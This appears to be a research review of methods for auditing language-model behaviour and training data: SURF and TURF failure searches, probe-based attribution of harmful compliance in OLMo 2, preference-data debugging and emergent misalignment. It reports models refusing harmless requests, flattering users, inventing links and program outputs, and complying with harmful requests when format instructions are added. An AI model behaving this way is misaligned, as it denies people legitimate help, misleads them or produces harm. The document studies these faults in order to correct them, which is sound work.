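In SURF, the auditor describes an unwanted behaviour in a rubric, and the method searches for what triggers it. A rubric about refusals or contradictions is unlikely to mention a harmless closing phrase such as "I hope it is correct", which Murray and colleagues describe as a common pattern in Tulu-3's outputs. Someone has to notice such a pattern before writing a rubric for it.

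### Failures in deployed models

The team searched six commercial models and Tulu-3 for five kinds of failure. Each search returned 75 prompts, and the table shows the percentage of these that led to a violation of the rubric.

| Kind of failure | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 | Grok 4.1 mini | Tulu-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary code | 28 | 15 | 32 | 0 | 12 | 4 | 47 |
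| Analysis that ignores the user's other needs | 12 | 91 | 39 | 63 | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Unnecessary maths | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 24 | 13 |
| Wrongly contradicting the user | 52 | 39 | 9 | 23 | 12 | 13 | 85 |
| Refusing a harmless request | 100 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 13 | 100 | 97 |

These percentages are a poor guide to how often an ordinary user would see a failure. With 15 parallel searches of 20 rounds each, SURF can try about 108,000 prompts and return the worst 75. A score of 100 means that SURF found many harmless requests that the model refuses, but these could still be a tiny share of all harmless requests.

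Low scores are also hard to interpret. Murray and colleagues note that the models may handle maths well, or SURF may be bad at finding maths failures. GPT-5.1 scored 0 for unnecessary code, yet in one of the paper's examples it answers a list of plans for different kinds of weather with a Python program. Repeating the word "if" seems to have been enough to trigger this.

Other examples are more troubling. A user told Opus 4.5 that they had accidentally locked their son in his room, and the model treated the message as a riddle whose answer was a donkey. Sonnet 4.5 refused to write an ordinary function for buying vouchers and warned that the request was dangerous and probably illegal. When a user asked Haiku 4.5 "Is 5+8=13?", it replied, "No, 5+8=13 is incorrect. The correct answer is 5+8=13."

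To check whether such failures recur, the team reworded the top 45 prompts from each of nine searches in 20 ways and collected 100 answers to every version. The models still failed tens of percent of the time on average, except in the maths search, and rewording reduced the rate only slightly. The failures are therefore repeatable, but this test does not identify their triggers, because the rewordings kept the substance of each prompt and probably the trigger too.

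To find what triggered Haiku's arithmetic failure, the team asked about 2+5=7 in dozens of ways, 20 times each. Haiku always answered "No" to "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" but never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?". Putting the sum in brackets also stopped the failure, but the team could not find a clear pattern in syntax or formatting. In one wording, the question was whether 2+5 is unequal to 7, so "No" was correct and should not count as a failure. Even so, the experiment shows that a behaviour can depend strongly on the prompt even when nobody can identify the feature responsible.

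A longer context can also weaken a trigger. When the team added the instructions that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, SURF found far fewer repeatable failures. The instructions may help partly because they describe the desired behaviour in detail, and partly because the extra text makes the prompt less like the training examples. Tulu-3 sometimes denies true claims about who invented something, but it did so less often when any other exchange came before the question, even one where the assistant correctly rejected a false claim about an invention. An auditor who tests only short, bare prompts may therefore overestimate how often a trigger will work in a finished product.

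### Tracing a behaviour to its training examples

A failure in a commercial model gives no direct evidence about its training data. Murray and colleagues suspect that such failures come from accidental associations, but outsiders can't check this for Claude or GPT-5.1. The researchers could check it for Tulu-3, and they built a tool called TURF (Tracing Unintended Responses via Features) to do so.

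Before analyzing any failure, TURF embeds ten short descriptions of each prompt in the training data and ten of each response. It sorts the prompt descriptions, but not the response descriptions, into 25,000 clusters, so that "informal tone" and "casual register" count as the same feature.

The auditor then supplies a failure. For example, a user asks for an explanation of mergesort, a sorting method, in ten words or fewer and without code, and the model gives a long answer full of code. One judge, a language model, writes descriptions of this answer without being told what is wrong with it. A second judge is given the rubric and picks the three descriptions most responsible for the failure. The team split the work because a single judge tended to write trivial descriptions such as "didn't follow instructions", which would not help find similar answers in the data.

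For each selected description, TURF retrieves the 1,000 most similar descriptions of responses in the training data. It looks up the prompts for those responses and counts how often each cluster of prompt features occurs among them. The likely trigger is the feature of the failed prompt whose cluster has the highest count.

When TURF traced unrequested code, the cluster for formal and elaborate vocabulary had a count of 831 out of 1,000. When it traced the claim that Ai2 made other companies' models, the cluster for questions about a model's creator had a count of 212. The larger count isn't necessarily better evidence, because TURF does not adjust the counts for how common a feature is. Only 220 prompts concern Tulu-3's maker, so a random selection of 1,000 examples would contain about 0.23 of them on average, and 212 is roughly 900 times that. If elaborate vocabulary occurred in 10% of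 all prompts, a random selection would contain about 100 such prompts, and 831 would be only about eight times that.

The counts also give the share of code-heavy answers that follow elaborate prompts, but an auditor who wants to predict behaviour needs the share of elaborate prompts that get code. The data on the word "elucidate" helps here, since most of its uses come from a coding dataset. TURF's candidates would be easier to compare if it scored clusters with NPMI or reported probabilities in both directions.

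Some failures come from bad examples rather than an accidental association between good ones. Tulu-3 sometimes answers short, simple questions with fiction. Its training data contains many reasonable questions with unreasonable answers. For example, a question about encouraging a child to read is answered with a story about a boy called Alex. Tulu-3 wrote in a literary style in about 8% of its answers to prompts of this kind. A developer does not need to work out the intended rule for such examples, because the answers are wrong for their prompts.

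### Triggers that lower test scores

The closing phrase does not harm Tulu-3's answers, but other surface features do. The maths dataset numinamath makes up 6.8% of Tulu-3's SFT data. LaTeX appears in 23% of its prompts, compared with 0.07% of prompts in the other maths datasets, and 65% of numinamath's responses use sympy, a Python package for algebra. Tulu-3 cannot run Python, so when it imitates these responses it may invent the program's output.

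To test whether LaTeX triggers this behaviour, Murray and colleagues took maths questions from another dataset and added LaTeX markup without changing their meaning. Tulu-3's use of sympy rose by 50%, and its accuracy fell because the invented outputs were often wrong. The behaviour persisted after reinforcement learning on maths problems, even though that training rewards correct answers.

An audit of the data could easily have missed this association. Suppose that LaTeX and sympy occur only in numinamath and occur independently of each other there. About 1.6% of all prompts would then contain LaTeX, 4.4% of all responses would use sympy, and 1.0% of examples would have both. NPMI would be about 0.59, just below the cutoff of 0.6 that Jiang and colleagues used on real text. But the probability of sympy given LaTeX would be 65%, so a search by conditional probability would rank the pair much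 higher.

Another experiment used the layout of Tulu-3's data-extraction tasks, which have headings such as "Context:" and ask for very short answers. The team gave 1,500 logical reasoning questions the same layout but did not ask for short answers. Tulu-3's responses became 70% shorter on average, often a single word, and its accuracy fell by 14%. Alibaba's Qwen2-7B, used as a control, changed only slightly, so the new layout did not make the questions much harder in general. However, a single control model is not enough to show that only Tulu-3's data was responsible.

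### Searching the data or the model

SURF starts from a trained model, and TURF starts from a failure that the model has already produced, so neither can check a dataset before anyone trains on it. The search over pairs of latents can, because it needs only the data and a reader model. But it returns many associations that the model may never learn, while SURF finds only failures that a model has actually produced.

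Developers could get around this by training a small model first, looking for failures in it, and correcting the data before paying to train a large one. Murray and colleagues measured three accidental habits in the 8, 70 and 405 billion parameter versions of Tulu-3, which share the same SFT data. The smallest model had the habits most consistently, but the larger ones had clearly learned them too. Three habits are too few to tell how many of a large model's problems would show up in a small one.

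The part of TURF that describes and clusters prompts doesn't need a trained model either. If an auditor also clustered descriptions of the responses, they could score every pair of prompt and response clusters, as Jiang and colleagues do with latents. This would turn TURF into an open search of the data, and it could cover features for which an autoencoder has no latent. It would take a lot of compute, because for a dataset the size of Tulu-3's, a language model would have to write about 9.4 million descriptions of prompts and as many of responses.

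## Experiments that change the data and retrain

The prompt tests on Tulu-3 showed what triggers its closing phrase, but not which training examples taught it. To find out which examples taught a behaviour, researchers can change the suspected ones, repeat the training from the same starting point and measure the behaviour again:

effect of the examples = P(behaviour | original data) − P(behaviour | changed data).

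If two training runs differ only in the changed examples, those examples must account for any difference between the resulting models. But removing examples also makes the dataset smaller, and training can give different results by chance. A good experiment therefore includes a control run in which researchers remove the same number of examples at random.

A clear drop in the behaviour after retraining without the examples shows that they contributed to it. If there is no drop, they may still have contributed, because other examples in the data may teach the same thing.

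### Clustering changes in behaviour

In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) ran experiments of this kind on OLMo 2, a family of models that Ai2 released along with its preference data and checkpoints from before and after DPO.

They started by looking for behaviours that DPO had changed. They gave a prompt p to the SFT model and the DPO model and got the responses r₀ and r₁. They then had the SFT model read both responses, averaged its activations over the tokens of each, and subtracted one average from the other:

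v_prompt = ā(p, r₁) − ā(p, r₀).

This vector represents how DPO changed the answer. Each training pair has a similar vector, computed from its preferred response y_c and its rejected response y_r:

v_pair = ā(x, y_c) − ā(x, y_r).

Training on the pair pushes the model in the direction its answer moved if the cosine similarity between v_prompt and v_pair is high, and in the opposite direction if the similarity is negative.

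The team computed these similarities for random training pairs and random prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. A standard clustering method then placed prompts with similar rows of numbers next to each other, and did the same for training pairs. Nobody had to name a behaviour for this step, but the vectors are dense and unlabelled, so a person had to read the texts in each cluster to work out what they had in common.

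One cluster concerned bold headings, and another concerned longer replies to greetings. Separate measurements confirmed both changes. On 500 random prompts, the DPO model used about six times as many bold markers as the SFT model, and its replies to short greetings averaged about 34 tokens instead of 20. A third cluster contained harmful requests that the SFT model refused and the DPO model answered. In the matching training pairs, a compliant response was marked as better than a refusal. The data also contained pairs in which the refusal was correctly marked as better, and these had negative similarities with the same prompts. Similar clusters appeared when the team drew new samples of 500 prompts and 500 pairs.

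The method also worked on OLMo 3, where it found a cluster of harmful role-play prompts. The SFT model gave harmful responses to these prompts 39.3% of the time and the DPO model 70.0%. The method picked out this cluster because the answers changed, so these rates may overstate the effect on role-play in general.

Like SURF and TURF, this search requires a trained model, so it can't check a dataset in advance.

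### Ranking training pairs with a probe

Each retraining experiment required a full DPO run, so Xiao and Aranguri studied one behaviour in detail. OLMo 2 refuses certain harmful requests, but after DPO it sometimes complies if the user adds a harmless instruction about the form of the answer. The 7-billion-parameter model complied in about 7% of its answers to such prompts, and the 32-billion-parameter model in about 25%. Before DPO, both almost always refused.

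The paper presents this behaviour as a discovery of the clustering method. On the project page, Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, the same researchers are more cautious and say they first noticed the behaviour through prompts with a very specific format in LMSYS-Chat-1M. The clusters mixed these prompts with general harmful requests, and the researchers do not claim that clustering alone would have found the behaviour again. The clusters are therefore good evidence that an open search can reveal a rise in harmful compliance, but not that it can find the trigger.

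To find the responsible training pairs, the team switched to a targeted search. They had a language model write 8,000 harmful requests and collected answers from both checkpoints, with and without an added instruction. They kept the 150 requests for which only the DPO model gave harmful answers, and only when the instruction was present. They averaged v_prompt over these requests to get a probe, which is a direction in activation space, and ranked all 378,341 training pairs by their cosine similarity to it.

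They also checked that the probe represented this behaviour rather than harmfulness in general. When they added the probe to the SFT model's activations, the rate of harmful answers rose from 0 to 29% on requests with an added instruction, but hardly changed on requests without one.

In the highest-ranked pairs, the prompt was a harmful request, often with detailed instructions about tone and format, and the preferred response complied while the rejected one refused. To produce the data, Ai2 had several models from a pool of 20 answer each prompt and used GPT-4o to score the answers. The highest-scoring answer became the preferred response, and one of the others, chosen at random, became the rejected response. These pairs may have arisen because GPT-4o scored answers partly on how well they followed instructions, which could easily put a compliant answer above a refusal.

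The table shows which parts of the study were open, which were targeted, and where a person made the decision.

| Step | How the team did it |
|---|---|
| Group prompts and training pairs by similarity | Open search |
| Decide what each cluster has in common | A person read the texts |
| Notice that an added instruction triggers compliance | A person noticed it in existing prompts |
| Choose this behaviour for retraining | The researchers chose it, mainly for its relevance to safety |
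| Build the probe and rank the training pairs | Targeted search from 150 examples |

### Removing pairs and switching labels

Xiao and Aranguri then changed the highest-ranked pairs and repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint. They removed the pairs in some runs and switched the labels in others, so that the rejected response became the preferred one. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers to 120 test prompts, with 100 answers per prompt. The percentage was 7.63% when the data was unchanged.

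| Pairs changed | Removed, chosen by probe | Removed at random | Switched, chosen by probe | Switched at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 5.13 | 6.78 | 6.38 | 7.68 |
| 12,000 | 3.30 | 8.18 | 6.33 | 5.16 |
| 30,000 | 2.86 | 6.67 | 1.66 | 4.96 |

Removing the probe's top 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the data, reduced harmful answers by 63%. Removing 30,000 random pairs had little effect. Together, these results are direct evidence that the pairs chosen by the probe, as a group, helped cause the behaviour, but they don't show how many of the 30,000 were needed.

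Switching the labels of the same pairs reduced harmful answers by 78%. Switching the labels of 30,000 random pairs reduced them by 35%, probably because wrong labels weaken everything that DPO teaches, so part of the 78% reduction did not depend on which pairs were chosen. Switching the pairs chosen by the probe gave 67% fewer harmful answers than switching random pairs. Both interventions lowered maths accuracy from 72.5% to about 68%. Removing pairs did not lower maths accuracy, so it seems the safer correction.

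Oddly, switching 12,000 random pairs worked better than switching 12,000 pairs chosen by the probe. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that a minimum number of corrected pairs is needed to overcome the noise in the data, but chance could also explain the result. The three runs with random removals ranged from 6.67% to 8.18%, and the published error bars cover only variation between test prompts, not between training runs. The gap between 2.86% and 6.67% is much larger than the spread across those three runs, so the main result for removal is fairly secure.

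The team also filtered the data by which model wrote the responses. For each of the 20 models, they calculated what share of its preferred responses appeared in the 3,000 highest-ranked pairs, then removed every pair with a response from the four models with the largest shares. This lowered the rate of harmful answers from 7.63% to 1.17%, a reduction of 84.7%, which the paper correctly rounds to 85%. Goodfire's project page gives 84%.

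The best result came from a variant of the probe that compares each training pair with each of the 150 vectors separately and uses the highest similarity. The four models chosen by the averaged probe gave a smaller reduction of 69%, to 2.33%.

Neither figure is directly comparable with the results for 30,000 pairs. The four models chosen by the variant wrote the preferred response in 92,622 pairs, so the team removed at least a quarter of the data. The team also did not run a control that removed four randomly chosen models. Even the most overrepresented model had only 1.4% of its preferred responses in the top 3,000, compared with 0.8% across the whole dataset. Removing a source is simple and did not reduce maths accuracy here, but it discards many pairs that probably had nothing to do with the behaviour.

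### Finding faults in preference data before training

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, look for faults in preference data before DPO begins. Their main dataset was Dolci, about 260,000 preference pairs that Ai2 assembled for OLMo 3. Their reader model was the model they were about to train, a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had already gone through SFT. They trained an autoencoder with about 65,000 latents on its activations and grouped latents that tend to be active together. This reduces the problem of one concept being split across many narrow latents.

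Their search starts from concepts in the responses. It first sorts the preference pairs into 512 groups according to the concepts that occur in either response, ignoring which response is preferred. For each pair i and each cluster m of latents, it then calculates

u(i,m) = average over the latents g in m of ( 1[c_g > 0.01] − 1[r_g > 0.01] ),

where c_g is the share of tokens in the preferred response on which latent g is active, and r_g is the same share for the rejected response. The value is positive if the preferred response contains more of the concept. Finally, it compares each group k with the rest of the data:

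Δ(k,m) = average u(i,m) inside group k − average u(i,m) outside it.

Suppose u for refusals averages −0.3 inside a group of requests for crime stories and 0.1 outside it. Then Δ is −0.4, so the labels in this group favour compliance much more than labels elsewhere do, and an auditor would want to read these pairs.

Subtracting the outside average removes effects common to the whole dataset. For example, longer responses activate more latents, so almost any concept may seem preferred if the preferred responses are longer. The subtraction also hides any concept preferred equally in every group, because its Δ would be zero everywhere. An auditor should therefore check the overall average of u too.

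The team kept only results whose effects had the same sign in two separate halves of the data. This filter is weak on its own, since half of all combinations without a real effect would pass by chance, and there are more than 400,000 in total. By default, the team also ranked the results by the smaller of the two effects, which is more useful because a large effect that arises by chance in one half is unlikely to recur in the other.

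Another version of the search starts from the prompts. It takes the examples where a cluster of prompt latents is most active and tests whether the preferred and rejected responses in those examples differ in an unusual way. This makes it better suited to finding triggers. Many of the prompt clusters it found cover only about 0.1% of the data, or 260 pairs.

Both versions are open searches, but a person still browses the ranked results, reads examples and decides which ones are faults. The team found several in Dolci:

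- In some pairs, the preferred response complied with a harmful request, often because the user had presented it as fiction.
- Answers about sensitive topics contained more links after DPO, and almost all of the links were invented.
- The model flattered users who asked profound-sounding but meaningless questions about physics.
- The model became better at naming the benchmark that a test question came from.
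- A cluster of fan fiction described characters passing gas in a pond and killing the fish. The preferred response wrote the scene and the rejected one declined.

Few developers would think to test for the last of these, which makes it a good example of what open search can add.

Bhalla and colleagues tested whether the search predicted what the model would learn by comparing the differences in the data with the changes in the model's answers after DPO. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in the observed changes when the search started from responses, and 58% when it started from prompts. The test used prompts from Dolci itself, so it shows that the model learned what the labels favoured on familiar prompts. Even when the overall figure is high, the predictions could still be wrong about a few rare behaviours.

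### Retraining with the faults corrected

The companion page, Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, describes the remedy mainly as correcting the dataset. Some of the methods in the paper do remove examples or individual tokens, but others leave the data unchanged and alter the training. In reward shaping, the team subtracts a concept's score from the reward,

r′(x,y) = r(x,y) − λ s_u(x,y),

where s_u measures how strongly the response y expresses the unwanted concept u, and λ sets the strength of the correction. If the preferred response scores well only because it contains the concept, the model has less reason to learn from that preference.

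In DPO, this amounts to adding λ times the difference in concept scores inside the logistic function. At the start of training, each pair's gradient normally has a weight of 0.5. If the added term is 2, the weight falls to about 0.12, roughly a quarter of its usual value. A negative λ would strengthen the concept instead.

The team also tried activation steering, which shifts the model's activations during training, and inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour. The idea is that the model need not change its general habits if the steering or the instruction already accounts for the behaviour. The table shows how well the corrections worked.

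| Fault | Result after retraining |
|---|---|
| Compliance with harmful requests | Reward shaping increased refusals of harmful requests in four models, mostly without more refusals of harmless ones |
| Invented links | Fell significantly, but not to the level before DPO |
| Flattery about physics | Fell on average, but not significantly |
| Unwanted fan fiction | Fell on average, but not significantly |
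| Naming benchmarks | Fell on average, but not significantly |

For the last four faults, the paper reports only the best of several methods, which makes the results look better than those of a method chosen in advance. Even so, only the links improved significantly.

The result for harmful requests is more encouraging, because it held for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and the models kept much of the accuracy they gained from DPO. Filtering the data worked less well than reward shaping. Bhalla and colleagues explain that removing examples can only stop the model from learning a behaviour, while reward shaping can also push it in the opposite direction. Goodfire, which is building these methods into a commercial product, attributes the improvement in safety to training on a "debugged" dataset. But the paper's most reliable method for this fault changed the reward, so its success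 doesn't show that removing the suspicious pairs would have been enough.

The fan fiction case shows why removing examples can fail. The team used text patterns to filter the relevant pairs out of the preference data, but DPO still made the behaviour somewhat more common. They found a much larger cluster of such stories in the SFT data. The model had probably learned the behaviour there, and other preference pairs may have strengthened it. An auditor who had searched only the preference data could easily have concluded that the removed pairs had no influence.

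Correlated features cause a similar problem. In another experiment, the team tried to reduce one formatting habit at a time, such as bold text, emojis or tables, but most methods also reduced the others. A probe for bold text, for instance, often detected elaborate formatting in general. Filters based on latents were more selective but reduced the intended habit less. So if a behaviour disappears after retraining, something about the changed examples mattered, but it may not have been the feature used to select them.

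The team also tested the corrections on planted traits. They rewrote about 5% of the SFT responses and replaced the responses for about 5% of the preference prompts, so that the preferred answers showed a trait such as cheerfulness or a habit of mentioning goblins. The model then mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to one set of prompts, and the corrections greatly reduced that share. They built the correction for each trait from examples of that trait, so the experiment tests whether they can suppress a fault they already know about. Goodfire reports that its search also found the goblin habit, but gives no figures.

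### Spanish code and English prose

Retraining on Dolci could not separate features that occur together in the data. Researchers can study this problem directly by building a dataset in which two features always occur together, training a model on it, and testing the model on examples that have only one of them.

In one such experiment, a language model learned to distinguish code with Spanish wording from English prose. It could get every training example right by recognising either code or Spanish. When it was then given Spanish prose and English code, it classified them by language.

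The experimenters repeated this with 37 features, including tone, layout, lying and the presence of a particular word. These gave 663 usable pairs of features, and they trained on each pair in both possible combinations. Most of the work used Qwen3-1.7B, a small model. For features i and j, they measured D(i,j), the average log-odds with which the classifier followed i instead of j on the separating examples. They found that they could give each feature a single strength S such that

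D(i,j) ≈ S_i − S_j.

The features' strengths work like chess ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result of a game. A difference of 3, for example, means odds of about 20 to 1 in favour of the stronger feature. When each pair's winner was predicted using strengths estimated from all the other pairs, the prediction was correct for 92.4% of pairs.

Language and the use of numbers in place of letters were among the strongest features, and both are visible throughout a text. Lying, harmfulness and flattery were among the weakest. So if a dataset's dishonest answers also share an unusual style, a classifier trained on it is likely to learn the style rather than the dishonesty. In a model with 27 billion parameters, harmfulness became more competitive, but the other safety-related features improved less.

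A feature's strength depends on the training method. The experimenters also trained linear probes on the unchanged model's activations, and a feature's strength for these probes closely followed how much it shifted the average activation. This relationship was much weaker for fine-tuning, where some short triggers had far more influence than their effect on the activations suggested. An auditor therefore can't rely on a probe trained on the same data to predict what fine-tuning will teach the model.

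Assigning each feature a single strength is also only an approximation. The model learned mood when one class was confident, happy texts and the other was hesitant, sad texts, but it learned confidence when the moods were swapped. When two features were about equally strong, repeating the training sometimes changed which one the model learned, and the model learned neither in about 40% of runs.

These experiments are less reliable than the published retraining studies. An AI system did most of the work, and the person who directed it thought at least one conclusion was probably wrong, though they did not think this of the overall findings. Most of the tests also involved classification rather than open-ended answers. In a smaller set of tests, however, SFT and DPO led models to rely on the same features when one feature was clearly stronger.

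### Consequences for ranking correlations

In the data with Spanish code and English prose, language and code predict the class equally well. They have the same NPMI with the class and the same conditional probabilities, so it was impossible to predict from co-occurrence counts that the model would learn language. The strength of a correlation in the data therefore does not determine what a model learns from it, and the top pair in a ranking by NPMI is not necessarily the most likely trigger.

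When several features accompany the same behaviour, an auditor who keeps only the highest-scoring one may discard the one the model uses. It is better to test them all on the trained model, as Jiang and colleagues did for Tulu-3.

The same problem may have contributed to OLMo 2's behaviour. Most requests with detailed instructions about form are presumably harmless, so the preference data usually rewards compliance with them. A model could learn to comply with harmless requests or with any request that contains such instructions, and the second rule may be easier to learn. The mislabelled pairs would then have strengthened a tendency that ordinary pairs also reinforced. This explanation is untested but consistent with the harmful answers that remained after the team removed 30,000 pairs.

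Before training, an auditor can at least count the examples that contain one feature without the other. In the experiments with 37 features, the effect of these counterexamples depended on their number, not their share of the data. Souly and colleagues found the same for planted triggers. A ranking of correlations would therefore be more useful if it also listed the number of counterexamples for each pair.

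Developers can add missing counterexamples, but this does not always work. The experimenters added a full set of texts with one of the two missing combinations, labelled according to the weaker feature. The model then classified the other missing combination correctly for 69% of feature pairs. The failures occurred mostly when the two features differed in strength by more than about 12.7, and they largely involved lying and other safety-related behaviours.

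## Direct comparisons of open search and targeted search

A developer who wants to remove examples or add counterexamples must first find the texts with the relevant feature. Targeted search suits this task, and open search can help identify which features to look for. Most comparisons so far test one technique, usually a sparse autoencoder, against simpler methods on one of these two tasks.

### The input each targeted tool needs

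The table lists common targeted tools, including one that Kowal, Paulo and colleagues introduced in *Concept Influence* (2026).

| Tool | What the auditor supplies | What it calculates for each text |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | A word or phrase | Number of matches, often with more weight for rare words |
| Similarity search | A query or an example text | Cosine between the two embeddings |
| Probe | Texts labelled for one property | Probability that the text has the property |
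| Influence function | An answer from the trained model | Estimated effect of the text on that answer |
| Concept Influence | A direction that represents a concept, and a test prompt | Estimated effect of the text on the concept's activation |

A probe computes s(w·a + b), where a is the text's activation, s is the logistic function, and training on the labelled texts sets w and b. An influence function estimates what would happen if one training example z counted slightly more:

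I(z) = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Here L(z) is the model's loss on the example, and φ measures the behaviour, such as the loss on an unwanted answer. The gradients ∇ describe how L and φ change with the model's weights. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and its inverse converts the example's gradient into an estimate of how the weights would move. For a language model, H is too large to compute exactly, so Kowal and colleagues use an approximation.

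They argue that a single answer is a poor description of a behaviour, because the highest-scoring training examples often just share words with that answer. They cite earlier work in which plain keyword search rivalled influence functions at finding the source of a fact. In one of their examples, a model recommended violent revenge and also mentioned identity checks and privacy law. Influence functions traced this answer to groups of training texts about legal terms, tax relief and cooking.

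Concept Influence keeps the formula but sets φ to v·a(x), the activation of a test prompt x along a direction v. The direction can be a probe's weights or a latent from an autoencoder, so an auditor could use a latent from an open search as v. With a direction for "evil", the method pointed to texts about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime for the revenge answer.

Kowal and colleagues also simplify the formula to get two scores that take less compute. Projection Difference is v·(a(x,y) − a(x,y′)), where y is the response in the training data and y′ is the model's own response to the same prompt. Vector Filter keeps only the first term, v·a(x,y). Neither score requires a trained copy of the model, so an auditor can compute them before fine-tuning. Vector Filter doesn't account for what the model already does, so it may give a high score to an example that would teach the model nothing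 new.

Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with Vector Filter, 142 with Projection Difference and 1,170 with Concept Influence, not counting the time to compute the inverse of H. At the same speed, scoring all 939,344 examples in Tulu-3's SFT data would take about 15 hours with Vector Filter and nearly 13 days with Concept Influence.

### Known concepts and unknown ones

Peng and colleagues developed their distinction between known and unknown concepts in response to two large negative results. In one, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) compared two classifiers on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. They trained one on the activations of Gemma 2 9B and the other on the latents of an autoencoder for the same model. The classifier trained on latents did no better, even when the labelled examples were few, unbalanced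 or partly mislabelled.

In the other study, Wu and colleagues (2025) generated texts with and without each of 500 concepts. Four simpler methods, including a probe and a plain question to a language model, detected the concepts better than an autoencoder did. After these results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give autoencoders lower priority.

Peng and colleagues attribute the detection result to lost information, since an autoencoder only approximates the original activation. This can't be the whole explanation, because a representation with less information can still be easier to learn from if it arranges the information well, particularly when there are few labels. Kantamneni and colleagues tested that case and found no advantage, which is stronger evidence against using latents as detectors than the loss of information alone. However, their classifiers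 used only the final token of each text, so the result doesn't directly apply to SAE embeddings, which take the maximum across all tokens.

In the same study, as Jiang and colleagues recount, Kantamneni and colleagues also found a latent that predicted whether a text in one dataset came from a person or an AI. The latent was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation, so the difference may well not hold in other datasets. An ordinary probe could have scored well using the same shortcut without anyone noticing, because its weights have no labels. The finding was a discovery in that nobody had suggested looking at punctuation, although the search was only partly open because the dataset already marked which texts came from a person.

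The negative results fit Peng and colleagues' view that autoencoders are less effective for acting on known concepts, although their paper also cites a growing number of good results with known concepts, especially where cost matters. Testing their claim about discovery requires comparing autoencoders with other discovery methods, because good results alone show only that autoencoders can discover concepts. The paper says that simpler methods are less equipped to list unknown concepts. This is plausible for probes, which need labels, but a language model can also read texts and propose concepts.

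### Searching for texts by property

Retrieval starts from a named concept, so on this view autoencoders should have no advantage in it. Jiang and colleagues tested retrieval on six collections of 10,000 texts. For each collection, they wrote 30 to 50 queries about properties such as "The user includes emojis or emoticons", and an LLM judge decided which texts had each property.

Their method finds latents whose labels resemble the query, has a language model choose and rank the relevant ones, and scores each text by a weighted sum of those latents' activations. In the strongest baseline, a language model wrote 18 short phrases that might occur in a matching text, and the team searched for each phrase using dense embeddings and combined the rankings.

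They measured the results by average precision. For each relevant text, this metric takes the share of texts ranked up to and including it that are relevant, then averages those shares. If the only two relevant texts are ranked first and fourth, the score is (1/1 + 2/4) / 2 = 0.75. The table gives the average score over all queries.

| Texts | Dense embeddings with phrases | SAE embeddings | Both combined |
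|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot prompts | 0.412 | 0.361 | 0.470 |
| Chatbot responses | 0.373 | 0.418 | 0.476 |
| Reasoning traces | 0.333 | 0.409 | 0.396 |
| The Pile | 0.446 | 0.443 | 0.530 |
| Biology abstracts | 0.524 | 0.529 | 0.585 |
| Short stories | 0.406 | 0.468 | 0.496 |

SAE embeddings did better on three collections, about equally well on two, and worse on chatbot prompts. The paper's claim that they generally match or outperform the baselines is therefore fair, but an auditor looking for triggers searches prompts, where SAE embeddings did worse. Combining the two rankings gave the best score on every collection except reasoning traces, where SAE embeddings alone did slightly better.

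Results for individual queries varied widely around the averages. For prompts that mix languages, the SAE search scored 0.810 and dense embeddings 0.235. For texts in a question-and-answer format, the scores were 0.945 and 0.513. But for prompts that ask for a fictional story, the SAE search scored 0.110 and dense embeddings 0.719. The top latent for that query was about requests for creative writing in general, which may partly explain the low score. Dense embeddings also did better at finding questions about programming in the Pile, scoring 0.759 against 0.197. The team picked these as extreme cases, using the best settings for each collection.

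The retrieval results are consistent with the probe tests, because the auditor supplied only a description, not labelled examples. Autoencoders can therefore be useful for known concepts when labels are missing. A probe trained on a few hundred labels from a language model might beat both methods in the table, but the benchmark did not include one.

### Finding the examples behind a behaviour

Influence functions and probes can also rank examples by their likely effect on training, as Xiao and Aranguri did with OLMo 2's preference pairs. Kowal and colleagues compared several such rankings on datasets that cause emergent misalignment. This happens when training on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations.

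In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on each of four datasets, which covered opinions, medical advice, code and school maths. Half of each dataset was ordinary and half was harmful or wrong. They ranked the examples by their estimated contribution to an "evil" trait, retrained the model without the highest-ranked ones, and had an LLM judge rate the trait from 0 to 100. Removing these examples lowered the rating substantially for every dataset. Of the ranking methods, Concept Influence worked best.

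The scores that need less compute did well when the training data resembled the test questions, as medical advice and opinions did. With the maths data, Vector Filter sometimes failed entirely to identify harmful examples. A wrong step in a sum doesn't look evil, so its activation may have little in common with the direction for evil, even if training on it makes the model more evil. Side effects of this kind are also the hardest for an auditor to anticipate.

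Training on the whole insecure-code dataset produced an evil rating of about 1, but training on only the most influential examples produced a rating about ten times as high. The number of bad examples can therefore be a poor guide to their effect.

The results were different for OpenAssistant, a real collection of conversations written by volunteers. The team trained on the examples that each method ranked as safest. Fine-tuning on all the data raised an instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and the evil rating from about 0.5 to 2.3. Vector Filter, which uses the simplest score, gave the best result of any method. A model trained on only the 5% of examples it ranked safest also reached 67, with an evil rating of 0.8. Evil ratings generally rose with the amount of training data, so part of the improvement probably came from using less data.

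In all these tests, the team named the trait before searching. Someone who didn't suspect "evil" answers would have had no direction to use. According to a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, however, Kowal and colleagues also used features from crosscoders (autoencoders that compare the activations of different models or layers) and report that this method detected data that plants a trigger and required no prior knowledge of the trigger. If this holds up on other datasets, researchers would not need to name a behaviour first.

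### Open search with latents or with a language model

Dataset diffing provides the most direct comparison between two kinds of open search. Jiang and colleagues compared the search over latents with two baselines in which a language model reads pairs of answers to the same prompt and lists how they differ. One baseline then summarises the lists, and the other clusters them.

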